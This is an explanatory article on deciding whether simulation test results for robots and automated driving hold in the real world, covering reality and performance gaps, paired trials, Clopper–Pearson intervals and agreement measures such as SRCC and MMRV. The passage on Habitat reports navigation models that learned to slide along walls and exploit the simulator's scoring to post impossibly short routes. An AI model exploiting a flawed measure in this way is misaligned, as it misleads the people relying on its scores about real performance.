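# Deciding when simulation results for autonomous systems hold in the real world

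## What it means for a simulated result to hold in reality

Simulation-based testing means running an autonomous system, such as a robot, a self-driving car or a software agent, in a computed model of its surroundings and recording how well it does. Developers use it because real-world trials are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a driving system would need to cover hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road to show, with statistical confidence, a fatality rate as low as that of human drivers. A software update can require new evidence. Robot trials are also slow, though on a smaller scale, because a person usually has to reset the scene after every run. *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, from Understanding Robots, reports that the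 startup Pantograph took a day and a half to run 160 trials of two language models on six physical robots.

A simulator removes most of that expense, but it only approximates reality. Someone, such as an engineer, safety assessor or regulator, therefore has to decide whether what happened in the simulation would also happen in the real world.

### A score from a simulated humanoid

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put nine language models in control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks came from household and light industrial work. For each task, a model had five practice episodes, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded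 in 61 of 100 episodes. Its headline score was 71.0 because partial progress earned credit. Every model always walked the robot to its goal without moving a package, but none got any laundry into the washing machine.

A 61% success rate in simulation does not establish that a physical G1 would succeed as often, and the real rate could be lower or higher. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that in every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms and never closed its fingers around it. Whether that works on real cardboard depends on friction, which in a simulator is a value someone chose. The laundry result could instead understate real performance, because cloth is hard to simulate and some of the failures may come from the simulated cloth rather than the models.

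There is some evidence that simulated results can hold on a real robot. In *HITCH*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to operate a G1 humanoid, and it completed 51% of episodes on one simulated benchmark and 42.5% on another. They then had a real G1 carry a box and walk to a goal, with no training data from the real robot. This demonstration shows that transfer is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

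### The policy, the simulator and the loop

The *policy* is the controller under test, meaning whatever turns observations into actions. When a language model drives a humanoid, the policy includes more than the model. In the Artificial Analysis test, a separate controller kept the robot balanced while the model wrote and ran code to direct it, so the result depends on both. Anthropic found in its own robotics tests that models mostly fail when they must control the joints directly, and that current models cannot control a humanoid at all without a pretrained policy underneath. Laurente-Ticong reports that when the evaluator Robocurve changed only the control software around GPT-6.2 Astra on physical robot arms, its successes at standing three bottles upright rose from 5 in 10 attempts to 10 in 10.

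A simulated result also depends on the robot's body. In Robots' Last Exam, a simulated benchmark described in *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* from the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5 of 16 whole workflows when it could move free-floating grippers nearly at will. With a simulated robot body attached, neither it nor any of the other eight models completed a single workflow. So "GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds 61% of the time" is incomplete even as a statement about the simulation, because it doesn't specify the body or the software controlling it. A real-world test has to use the same full stack, including the balance controller, or the comparison is between two different policies.

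The *simulator* models how the world changes when the robot acts and what the robot's sensors report about it. Designers choose how much of each to compute. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a benchmark for household robots working with smart-home devices, the robots move kinematically, meaning a planner finds a route wide enough for the body and the body follows it. The robots cannot trip because the simulator doesn't compute the forces that would trip them. A high score in such a simulator may be good evidence about planning and coordination, but it is no evidence about balance.

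An *open-loop* test feeds the policy a fixed recording and checks its outputs, while in a *closed-loop* test the system's actions change what it observes next. If a driving policy steers slightly too far left on every frame, the error never builds up in an open-loop test, because each new frame comes from the original drive, in which the car stayed in the middle of its lane. In a closed-loop test the car drifts left, encounters a view of the road it may never have seen in training, and may steer even worse. Lambertenghi and colleagues point to studies in which the two methods disagreed about which inputs cause failures, so passing an open-loop test is weak evidence for any claim about how a moving system will behave.

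A closed loop need not be simulated throughout. Engineers who test driving systems distinguish four set-ups:

- *Model-in-the-loop*: the driving logic and its environment are both computational models.
- *Software-in-the-loop*: the actual driving software runs against a simulated environment.
- *Hardware-in-the-loop*: physical hardware, such as the car's electronic control unit, receives simulated inputs.
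- *Vehicle-in-the-loop*: a physical car responds to surroundings that are partly or wholly virtual.

Lambertenghi and colleagues note that these labels do not specify which components are real, and prefer to record that separately for six of them: the road and weather, the other road users, sensing, localization (working out where the car is), actuation and vehicle motion, and the computer and software doing the driving. What a test can show depends on which of these are real. If a real car brakes for a pedestrian who exists only as data injected into its software, the test provides evidence about the brakes and tyres, but not about whether the camera would have detected a real pedestrian at dusk.

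### The reality gap and the performance gap

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that people conflate when they speak casually of "the sim-to-real gap". The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated and real environments, while the *performance gap* is the difference between one policy's scores in them.

The reality gap has two main parts. Write $s$ for the state of the robot and its surroundings, $a$ for an action, $T$ for the dynamics (the probabilities of the next state, given $s$ and $a$) and $O$ for the sensor model (the probabilities of each observation, given $s$). With $\mathcal{M}_r$ for the real environment, $\mathcal{S}_r$ for its states and $D$ for some measure of how much two probability distributions differ, the dynamics gap and the perception gap are

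$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{M}_r}\big[\,D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{S}_r}\big[\,D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

The dynamics gap is the average difference between what would happen next in the simulator and what would happen next in reality, taken over situations and actions that occur in the real system. The perception gap is the same average for what the sensors would report. Many parts of a robot contribute to the dynamics gap. Simulators usually treat its links as perfectly rigid, though real ones bend and vibrate. They rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load, reducing the motors' maximum torque.

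The formula averages the gap without specifying which policy chose the actions. If engineers check their simulator against recordings of an old controller, a new controller may steer into situations that the recordings never covered. A small measured gap does not establish that the simulator is accurate in those situations.

For the performance gap, let $R$ be the reward at each step and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. The expected score of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mathcal{M}$ is

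$$J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where $a_t$ is the action the policy picks at step $t$ and the upper limit $T$ is the length of the run. If a finished task earns one point, anything else earns nothing and there is no discount, $J$ is just the success rate. The performance gap compares the simulated environment $\mathcal{M}_s$ with the real one:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\mathcal{M}_s,\mathcal{M}_r,\pi) = \big|\,J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi)-J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)\,\big|$$

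Since $\pi$ appears in the formula, a simulator has a separate performance gap for each policy. The task must also be the same in simulation and reality. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for robot arms with 42 simulated tasks and 18 physical ones. Expert human operators succeeded 76% of the time in simulation and 100% of the time on the physical robots. The 24-point difference is not a performance gap, because the physical tasks were different from the simulated ones, and the operators used virtual-reality equipment in one case and a matching set of leader arms in the other.

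### Why neither gap settles the other

A small reality gap does not guarantee a small performance gap, as the example of the box between the palms shows. Two palms pressing with force $F$ can hold up a weight of at most $2\mu F$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. Suppose the box weighs 20 newtons (about two kilograms) and the simulator sets $\mu = 0.5$. A policy that presses with 50 newtons can hold up 50 newtons, and one that has learned to press with only 21 can hold up 21, so both succeed in simulation every time.

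Now let the real cardboard be 5% more slippery, with $\mu = 0.475$. The gentle policy can hold 19.95 newtons and drops every box, so its performance gap is 100 percentage points. The firm policy would go on succeeding with $\mu$ as low as 0.2, an error of 60% in the simulator. (It might crush a box of eggs, but that is a different requirement.)

Aljalbout and colleagues argue that an exact replica of reality is neither achievable nor necessary, because a policy that tolerates the differences can transfer from a crude simulator. They cite four-legged robots crossing rough terrain and racing drones that beat human champions after learning in simulation. But policies can also score very well in a simulator by exploiting its errors. A slight mismatch that nobody thought to check can also matter. Fetch Robotics tested a warehouse robot in a simulation where people always walked to the nearest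 robot. Real people did not, and Understanding Robots reports that, in the company's experience, this small difference had "a huge impact" on its algorithms.

Robustness is therefore useful, but it cannot replace a check against reality, because engineers can only vary the conditions they have thought of. A Fauna Robotics robot walked well on almost every surface until a very high-friction textured carpet tripped it, and the company then bought many carpets.

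### False confidence and false alarms

A tester usually wants a verdict rather than a distance between distributions. That verdict can be wrong in two ways. *False confidence* occurs when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality. A *false alarm* is a failure in simulation that does not occur in reality. Both terms apply to a single scene or a whole system.

The size of the performance gap is a poor guide to whether a simulated result holds in reality. Suppose a buyer requires a 70% success rate. A robot that scores 95% in simulation and 80% in reality has a gap of 15 points, but it meets the requirement in both. If another robot scores 71% in simulation and 69% in reality, the gap is only two points, but the simulation wrongly predicts that the robot will meet the requirement. The formula also takes the absolute value of the difference, so the gap is the same whether the simulator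 overestimates the robot's success rate by ten points or underestimates it by ten.

Averages can also hide disagreement on individual scenes. Suppose the physical G1, like the simulated one, succeeded in 61 of 100 matched scenes. The performance gap would be zero, yet the two sets of successes might share as few as 22 scenes. In that worst case, the robot would have passed in simulation all 39 scenes that it failed in reality, and its 39 simulated failures would all be false alarms.

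The two errors harm different people. A false alarm harms the developer, whose engineers look for a defect that exists only in the simulator, and it may also cause a delay for customers. False confidence harms people near the machine, such as a pedestrian, a warehouse worker or someone in their own kitchen. It harms the developer too, but later, and only if someone traces the accident back. Since the developer normally picks the simulator, the party harmed by false alarms also controls the trade-off between the two errors. That seems a good reason for an outside assessor to ask for the two rates separately, and to distrust a single accuracy figure that combines them.

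False alarms are still easy to underrate. The experts in RoboDojo each had more than 1,000 hours of practice operating simulated robots, yet they failed 36% of the time on tasks that demanded precision. Some of those failures will be due to the difficulty of the tasks, but others may well be due to the simulated contact or the virtual-reality controls, and a policy that fails the same tasks may be failing for the same reason.

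### What makes a verdict interpretable

The literature on simulation testing has no agreed definition of "interpretable". Lambertenghi and colleagues find that researchers also use *fidelity*, *realism* and *validity* inconsistently, for anything from the faithfulness of a sensor signal to the plausibility of a traffic scene. For someone making a decision, a verdict is interpretable if it gives the claim, the conditions in which it was checked, the size of the error in units the reader understands and, where possible, the cause.

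For the humanoid, such a verdict might be that the simulation overstated the robot's success rate by 12 percentage points in 50 matched trials on dry, level floors with boxes under two kilograms. It might add that most of the excess disappeared once engineers corrected the simulated friction of the robot's palms. These figures are invented, but a warehouse manager could challenge a verdict this specific by objecting that her floors are wet or that 50 trials are too few.

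A realism score of 0.87 has no units or direction, and a reader cannot tell whether the missing 0.13 comes from shadows on the wall or from the brakes. Realism usually means resemblance, and a simulated image can closely resemble a camera image yet differ in the one feature the policy relies on. Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that a smaller discrepancy does not by itself establish that simulated and physical tests would reach the same verdict. Any composite score, including an average over aspects of realism, also depends on what goes into it. GPT-6 Astra briefly topped RoboDojo's simulated leaderboard because enough of the 42 tasks rewarded general knowledge, its strength, to outweigh the precise movements it struggled with. A couple more tasks requiring precise movement might have put another model first.

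Simulator developers can reasonably use a single score to check whether a new version is better than the last, but it is the wrong measure for the person who decides whether to approve the robot.

Research practice still falls short of the fuller kind of verdict. Of the 235 studies of the reality gap in driving tests that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 94% reported a procedure for measuring the gap or validating a remedy, but only 61 used measures from more than one of the relevant families: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that measures only how camera images differ cannot show whether the difference changed what the car did. Even using measures from more than one family does not by itself establish which discrepancy caused which wrong verdict.

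The cause of the error is the hardest element of a verdict to supply. A verdict without it is still usable in the conditions where someone measured the error, but it is a poor guide to other conditions. Engineers who know that a robot drops boxes because its battery sags under load can predict trouble with heavier boxes. If they know only that it drops 12 more in every hundred than it did in simulation, they will have to test the heavier boxes too.

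## Stating the claim and running matched trials

A simulator can be accurate enough to support one claim about a real robot but not another. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) ran five policies with identical weights on an SO-101, a low-cost robot arm, and in a simulated copy of its set-up. The policies ranked in the same order in both, but the simulation overestimated every success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points. A buyer could therefore have used the simulation to choose among the five policies, but not to estimate how often the best one would work on the real arm.

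### Four claims

Suppose a company tests a delivery robot in simulation and claims that the real robot will complete 80% of its deliveries. The evidence has to come from a representative sample of the deliveries the robot will face, and any constant bias in the simulator shifts the estimate by the same amount.

The company might claim only that its new policy beats the old one. A simulator that overstates both policies' performance equally can still rank them correctly, but distinguishing policies with similar success rates takes many trials. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, with a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and a 20% risk of missing one that is. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents tests that need fewer trials, in which evaluators check the evidence as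 it comes in and score more than pass or fail.

A claim that a particular failure will occur, such as a robot tipping over at a certain kerb, can be tested without a representative sample. Engineers can search the simulation for the worst case and then re-create it physically. One real fall confirms that the failure is possible, but not how often customers will see it. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that scenarios chosen to expose failures do not show how often those failures happen on the road. An attempt without a fall does not prove the simulation wrong either. If the real robot tips over one time in ten, there is a 35% chance that it will stay upright in all of ten attempts.

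The hardest claim to support is that the robot will not break a safety limit, such as a maximum speed near pedestrians. No number of clean runs can prove this, though a single violation refutes it. After 20 clean runs in 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of clean runs still extends down to 83.2%, or about one violation in every six runs. Showing with 95% confidence that violations occur in fewer than one run in a thousand takes about 3,000 real runs without a violation. Few robotics teams can run that many trials, so they usually rely on simulation more heavily for safety limits than for any other claim, even though simulator errors would do the most harm there.

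The team should write down its chosen claim, the test conditions and the pass mark before the first trial. Otherwise, if the robot misses an 80% pass mark, the team can present the same results as evidence that the new policy beats the old one, without disclosing that the claim has changed.

### Setting up the pairs

A *paired trial* runs the same policy from matched starting conditions once in simulation and once in reality. A hard scene is then hard in both runs, and the team can see which scenes produce different results.

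The team first has to decide which conditions the claim covers. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) define a distribution of real environments, draw from it at random and build a simulated counterpart for each draw. They then choose at random which draws to run on the physical robot, so that nobody can favour the scenes that are easy to set up. They use the paired real and simulated results to correct the results of a much larger batch of simulated runs. In practice, the distribution is limited to what the lab can obtain. Theirs consisted of about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, so a claim about real kitchens would need further argument.

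Researchers can match the starting states by arranging the real scene to fit the simulation, or do the reverse. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes a simple method that samples object positions in simulation, overlays the rendered image on the live camera picture, and has a person move the real objects until the two images match. In *SceneRig*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead reconstructed each simulated scene from a camera image of the real one. Their trials therefore tested the reconstruction as well as the physics, and a simulated trial counted as a failure if the software left out an object the task required.

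Small differences in starting conditions can outweigh every other factor in a trial. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of two shirt-folding policies that succeeded 72% and 80% of the time. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth, so a team that used different starts for each policy could have found almost any difference between them. After someone reorganised the lab, one policy fell from 13 successes in 20 trials to none in 8, from the same starting arrangements. A simulation that agreed with the earlier trials would have looked worthless when compared with the later ones, though it had not changed. It seems worth repeating a few old real trials before each new session.

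The simulated and real trials also need the same definition of success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues report that three of them once watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called it a failure and one a success. They recommend that the behaviour's designer write the criterion beforehand and that someone else judge the runs without knowing which policy is running. Criteria vary widely when nobody fixes them. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, found one grasping paper in which the robot had to hold an object for 20 seconds and another in which half a second in simulation was enough.

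Simulated and real trials can share a success criterion but end under different rules. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) counted a simulated trial as a failure if it exhausted its budget, but set no preset limit on time or model calls for real trials. A slow policy could therefore fail only in simulation, for a reason unrelated to physics.

The simulated and real runs must use the same version of the policy, with the same settings, even those that seem like minor implementation details. *Physical AI* counts a change in the control rate, or in how many past observations the policy sees, as a change in the system under test. Badithela and colleagues also set the same random seed in both runs for policies that use random numbers to choose their movements.

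Repeated runs show how much of the disagreement between simulated and real results is chance. A robot may grasp a cup from one position and miss it from a centimetre away, so Badithela and colleagues ran each simulated trial from 20 starting positions within a two-centimetre square around the real one and averaged the scores. The correlation between paired simulated and real scores was 0.72 for one policy and 0.59 for another. When they left out the second policy's hardest starting position, its correlation fell to about −0.05. The remaining positions were easy, so real performance differed only subtly between them, and the simulation did not predict those differences. Real runs from one starting position can differ too, so some pairs should include a second real run. More runs make the average more precise, but they do not correct modelling errors such as a wrong friction value.

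Finally, the team should record the whole trajectory (positions, commands, contacts, camera images and their timing) because a pass or fail result omits most of the evidence. One pancake-flipping policy tested by Kress-Gazit and colleagues succeeded in 4 of 23 runs (17%). It flipped the pancake every time but usually failed to pick it up afterwards. A simulated robot that kept dropping the spatula could also score 17%, but for an unrelated reason. To catch such differences, *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) compares the stages at which simulated and real trials stop.

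### What a handful of trials can show

A robot that succeeds in 4 of 5 real trials has an observed success rate of 80%. The textbook margin of error puts its true rate between 45% and 115%, which is absurd, because that formula breaks down for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* avoids the problem by using exact binomial probabilities. For $k$ successes in $n$ independent trials, its 95% limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

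$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025$$

The lower limit is the success rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which a result this bad or worse would occur only 2.5% of the time. With 4 successes in 5 trials, the upper limit $p_U$ solves $1-p_U^5=0.025$. The interval runs from about 28% to 99%, so the trials rule out very low success rates but little else.

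With 16 successes in 20, the observed rate is still 80% and the interval is about 56% to 94%. A buyer who requires 70% still can't tell whether the robot qualifies. With 80 successes in 100, the lower limit is just above 70%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, gives a similar rule of thumb that, for success rates near 50%, ten trials leave a margin of about 30 percentage points either way and a hundred leave about 10.

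These figures assume independent trials. Twenty runs by one operator, on one table, in one afternoon's light, may carry much less information than twenty spread over a month. Readers also need to know $n$ to interpret the figures. Abuelsamen surveyed the methods of 113 papers on robot hands, and only 70 of them state how many trials a reported success rate is based on.

### The two-by-two table

Paired trials allow a comparison that two separate success rates do not. Take 100 invented pairs:

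| | Success in reality | Failure in reality |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Success in simulation** | 50 | 20 |
| **Failure in simulation** | 20 | 10 |

The success rate is 70% on both sides, so the measured performance gap is zero. Yet 40 of the pairs disagree. Call the four cells $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, reading along the rows. For outcomes that are either success or failure, the Pearson correlation is

$$\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}=\frac{50\cdot 10-20\cdot 20}{\sqrt{70\cdot 30\cdot 70\cdot 30}}=\frac{100}{2100}\approx 0.05$$

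The real robot succeeded in 50 of the 70 scenes (71%) where the simulated robot succeeded, and in 20 of the 30 scenes (67%) where the simulated robot failed. The average success rate was 70% both in simulation and in reality, but the simulation gave almost no help in predicting which scenes would go wrong.

The simulated and real outcomes may differ because the simulator is wrong about which scenes are hard, or because all the scenes are equally hard and each run succeeds or fails by chance. If each run has a 70% chance of success regardless of the scene, even a perfect simulator will agree with reality in only 58% of pairs ($0.7^2+0.3^2$), close to the rate in the table. A second real run of each scene can separate the two explanations. If the two real runs disagree as often as the simulated and real runs do, a better simulator will not help.

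Luo and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern with π0.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) policy that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs movements. It succeeded in 33 of 50 real episodes and in 33 of the 50 simulated copies, but the outcomes matched in only 36 pairs, with seven disagreements in each direction. In this case, the simulated outcomes did help predict the real ones. The real robot succeeded in 26 of the 33 episodes where the simulation succeeded (79%) and in only 7 of the 17 where it failed (41%).

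The other 7 simulated successes are cases of false confidence, about 21% of the scenes that passed in simulation. The Clopper–Pearson interval for that rate runs from 9% to 39%. So 50 pairs, a respectable number for this field, are too few to tell whether 9% or 39% of the simulator's passes are wrong.

Disagreements can also lean to one side. With a second VLA policy, Luo and colleagues recorded 20 real successes and 13 simulated ones, with 12 scenes succeeding only in reality and 5 only in simulation. Hickok's simulated arm erred the other way, overestimating every policy. In paired trials, an overestimate means that more scenes succeed only in simulation than only in reality. McNemar's test, the standard one for such tables, uses only the pairs that disagree and estimates how likely chance alone would be to split them at least that unevenly. An even split like the 20 and 20 above gives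 no sign of bias, while a split of 35 and 5 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. A safety assessor should worry more about a simulator that overestimates success, because most of its errors are scenes that succeed in simulation but fail in reality.

### What driving studies compare

Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared sets of paired driving tests that report this full table and separate routine scenes from those near the pass mark. Their October 2026 mapping of the research gives an idea of what exists instead. They searched Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed literature, for English-language work on driving tests published since 2018, and found 4,195 publications. They removed those from venues whose peer review they could not verify, which left 3,186, and three reviewers narrowed these to 235 studies. The reviewers agreed well when all three classified the same ten pilot studies,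 but they later divided most of the screening, so some inclusions rest on one person's judgement. The method also leaves out most of the work companies do in private.

Of the 235 studies, 103 only try to reduce the reality gap, 56 only measure it and 76 do both. For each study the reviewers recorded what was real and what was simulated in each of the six components of the test, and did the same for the *reference*, meaning whatever the study compared its results with:

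| Component | Simulated in the test | Real in the reference | Missing from the reference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scenario (road and weather) | 118 | 141 | 53 |
| Actors (other road users) | 112 | 112 | 87 |
| Perception | 93 | 112 | 88 |
| Localization | 82 | 67 | 144 |
| Actuation (steering, brakes, vehicle motion) | 87 | 64 | 147 |
| Control (computer and driving software) | 88 | 54 | 152 |

The references become less complete towards the bottom of the table. In 147 studies, or 63%, the reference has no steering, brakes or vehicle motion. That may be fine for a study of camera images, but such a reference cannot show whether a car would have stopped in time. The table also counts recordings as "real". Five of the 55 studies whose reference was real throughout ran no physical experiment and used existing recordings, which cannot respond to what the car does.

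Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that using real components does not by itself show that a simulated and a physical test would reach the same verdict. The verdict changes only if a difference between the tests alters the car's behaviour enough to cross the pass mark. For example, a test might use a real car on a real track and simulate only a pedestrian and the camera images that show her. Those images might reach the software a tenth of a second sooner than a real camera's would, and at 50 km/h the car travels 1.4 metres in that time. If the car stopped one metre short of the pedestrian in the test, it would have hit her on the road, even though nearly everything in the test was real, but if it stopped ten metres short, the same delay would not change the verdict.

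Evidence about each of those steps is scarce. Of the 61 studies with measures from more than one of the four families, only nine cover at least three and only three cover all four. The reviewers could not tell from the data they extracted how many of these studies traced a difference in sensing to a changed verdict. Guidelines from the UN's vehicle regulators already recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones. But outsiders usually could not compile the two-by-two table from the published research, because 188 of the 235 studies report no public code, data or other test material.

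## Measuring whether simulated and real scores agree

The two-by-two table compares simulated and real runs of a single policy, scene by scene. Developers often have several policies, or several versions of one, and want to know whether the policy that does best in simulation will also do best on the robot. To check how well a simulator predicts this, they give each policy one score in simulation and one in reality, then measure how well the two sets of scores agree.

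### Four measures of agreement

Take four invented policies with these success rates:

| Policy | Real | Simulated | Simulated minus real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

Write $R_i$ for the real score of policy $i$, $S_i$ for its simulated score, $N$ for the number of policies, and $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ for the averages. The *sim-to-real correlation coefficient* (SRCC) is the Pearson correlation between the two lists:

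$$\text{SRCC}=\frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}}$$

The SRCC measures how closely the policies follow a straight line when their real success rates are plotted against their simulated ones. It is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 when there is no linear relationship and −1 for a perfect falling line. Here it is 0.97. A high value supports the claim that big differences between policies in simulation go with big differences in reality, but it does not show that any particular simulated success rate is right. A simulator that halved every success rate would still get an SRCC of 1, because the line can have any upward slope.

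*Spearman's rank correlation* uses only the order of the policies. If $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s simulated and real ranks, and there are no ties, then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

The simulation ranks C above B, so two policies are each one place out and $\rho = 1-\frac{6\cdot 2}{4\cdot 15}=0.80$. Spearman's $\rho$ supports a claim about order, but it counts every swap of neighbours equally, however far apart their real scores are. If B really succeeded 75% of the time and C only 25%, the ranks and $\rho$ would not change, but anyone who chose C over B would get a robot that fails three times as often.

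The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) weights each mistake by its real cost:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when simulation and reality disagree about whether policy $i$ is worse than policy $j$, and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest real difference among the pairs that the simulator misorders, then averages these values over all policies. B and C contribute 0.05 each and the others contribute 0, so the MMRV is 0.025. If the real scores were 75% for B and 25% for C, it would be 0.25. A low MMRV supports the claim that the simulator's ranking mistakes involve small real differences. Because it is an average, it understates the largest of these differences, which is 0.05 in this example.

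Claims about absolute success rates need the *mean bias*:

$$\text{bias}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(S_i-R_i)$$

The bias is −0.1125, so the simulated success rates are about 11 percentage points too low on average. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in this sum, so a bias near zero means little without the individual differences. Knowing the bias is also not enough to correct the scores, since adding 11 points to each would still leave B almost nine points too low.

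In this example, the ranking is nearly right but the absolute scores are wrong. A company that wants the best policy would correctly pick A. A buyer who requires a 50% success rate would reject B, even though B meets that requirement in reality.

The real scores are also estimates. Distinguishing a score of 55% from one of 60% would take about 1,500 real trials per policy, at the same error risks that require 356 per policy to distinguish 60% from 70%. If each policy had only 20 real trials, the true order of B and C might well be the reverse of the measured one, in which case the simulator's one apparent mistake would be the correct ranking.

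### The robots that slid along walls

The SRCC comes from *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020), which examined whether the results of a simulated robot navigation contest would have held on a physical robot. In the contest, held in 2019, a virtual robot had to reach given coordinates in an unfamiliar place in Habitat, a simulator of scanned building interiors. For the study, the researchers set up a lab room with cardboard obstacles in three arrangements, scanned each one and loaded the scans into Habitat. Nine navigation models with different sensors and training then drove five routes through each arrangement, three times per route, both in simulation and on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

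Under the contest's settings, the SRCC for success was 0.18. Nearly every model succeeded almost every time in simulation, so the simulated scores hardly distinguished models whose real success rates varied widely. The team also scored *success weighted by path length* (SPL), which gives a successful run less credit the further the robot strays from the shortest route. The SRCC for SPL was 0.603, and the simulator ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

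Much of the trouble came from how Habitat handled collisions. A virtual robot that hit a wall slid along it instead of stopping, which is common in simulators built on game technology because it makes steering more pleasant for people. The simulator then measured the step as a straight line between the robot's starting and ending positions, even if that line cut through the wall. Models trained by trial and error in Habitat learned to push into obstacles and slide past them, and their routes were scored as shorter than any possible route. The real robot could not slide this way because its bump sensors made it stop on contact.

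Kadian and colleagues then searched for better settings. They tried sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements, and kept the combination with the highest SRCC, which had no sliding and no movement error. The SRCC rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and the number of misordered pairs fell from nine to five. The bias also shrank. The nine models averaged an SPL of 0.57 in reality, against 0.67 in the contest's simulation and 0.52 in the tuned one.

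Removing sliding from the simulator should help with models that the team never tested, because real robots do not slide through corners. It is more surprising that the best setting had no movement error, since real robots do move imprecisely. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of movement error did not match the conditions in the lab. If so, the tuned simulator predicts scores better than the original but is still wrong about how the robot moves.

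### SIMPLER and the cost of a ranking mistake

Robot arms are harder to simulate than robots that only drive around, because the outcome depends on contact with objects. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) presents SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common laboratory set-ups for testing policies trained on real data. SIMPLER was designed to help a developer tell which of two policies is better, not to reproduce real success rates. Li, Hsu and colleagues found the existing measures unsuitable for that purpose, so they introduced mean maximum rank violation (MMRV).

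One objection to Pearson correlation is that it penalizes a simulator whose scores rise nonlinearly with the real ones, even if it ranks every policy correctly. It can also vary widely when the policies are about equally good, because chance then determines most of the differences in their scores. Spearman correlation fixes the first problem but ignores how much worse one policy really is than another when the simulator ranks them in the wrong order.

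Li and colleagues tested six policies on three tasks with Google's robot: picking up a drink can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing drawers. The SRCC averaged 0.924 and the MMRV 0.056. For comparison, they ranked the same policies by how closely each predicted the recorded actions in demonstrations it was not trained on, which requires neither a robot nor a simulator. This gave an average correlation of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375. Simulation therefore matched the real scores much better than this simpler method did, and many developers have to choose between the two.

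The SRCC is less impressive than it looks. Three of the six policies were checkpoints of the same model, RT-1, taken at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through and at the end. Almost any simulator would show that a barely trained policy performs worse than a fully trained one.

MMRV can stay the same while absolute error changes, as one of their side experiments shows. They tested three policies on the drawer tasks with seven combinations of fixes meant to make simulated images look more like real ones. In five of the seven, MMRV was exactly 0.087, while the average gap between simulated and real success rates ranged from 20 to 33 percentage points. MMRV changes only when two policies swap places in the ranking, and three policies form only three pairs.

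### A general benchmark and a matched simulation

SIMPLER reproduced particular laboratories in simulation, but many researchers test on a general benchmark whose robots, objects and cameras differ from their own. *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations* (Silwal, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches for five visual representations, which are pretrained neural networks that turn camera images into input for a policy. The whole study covered five tasks on three kinds of robot, with 348 experiments and more than 110 hours of work on hardware.

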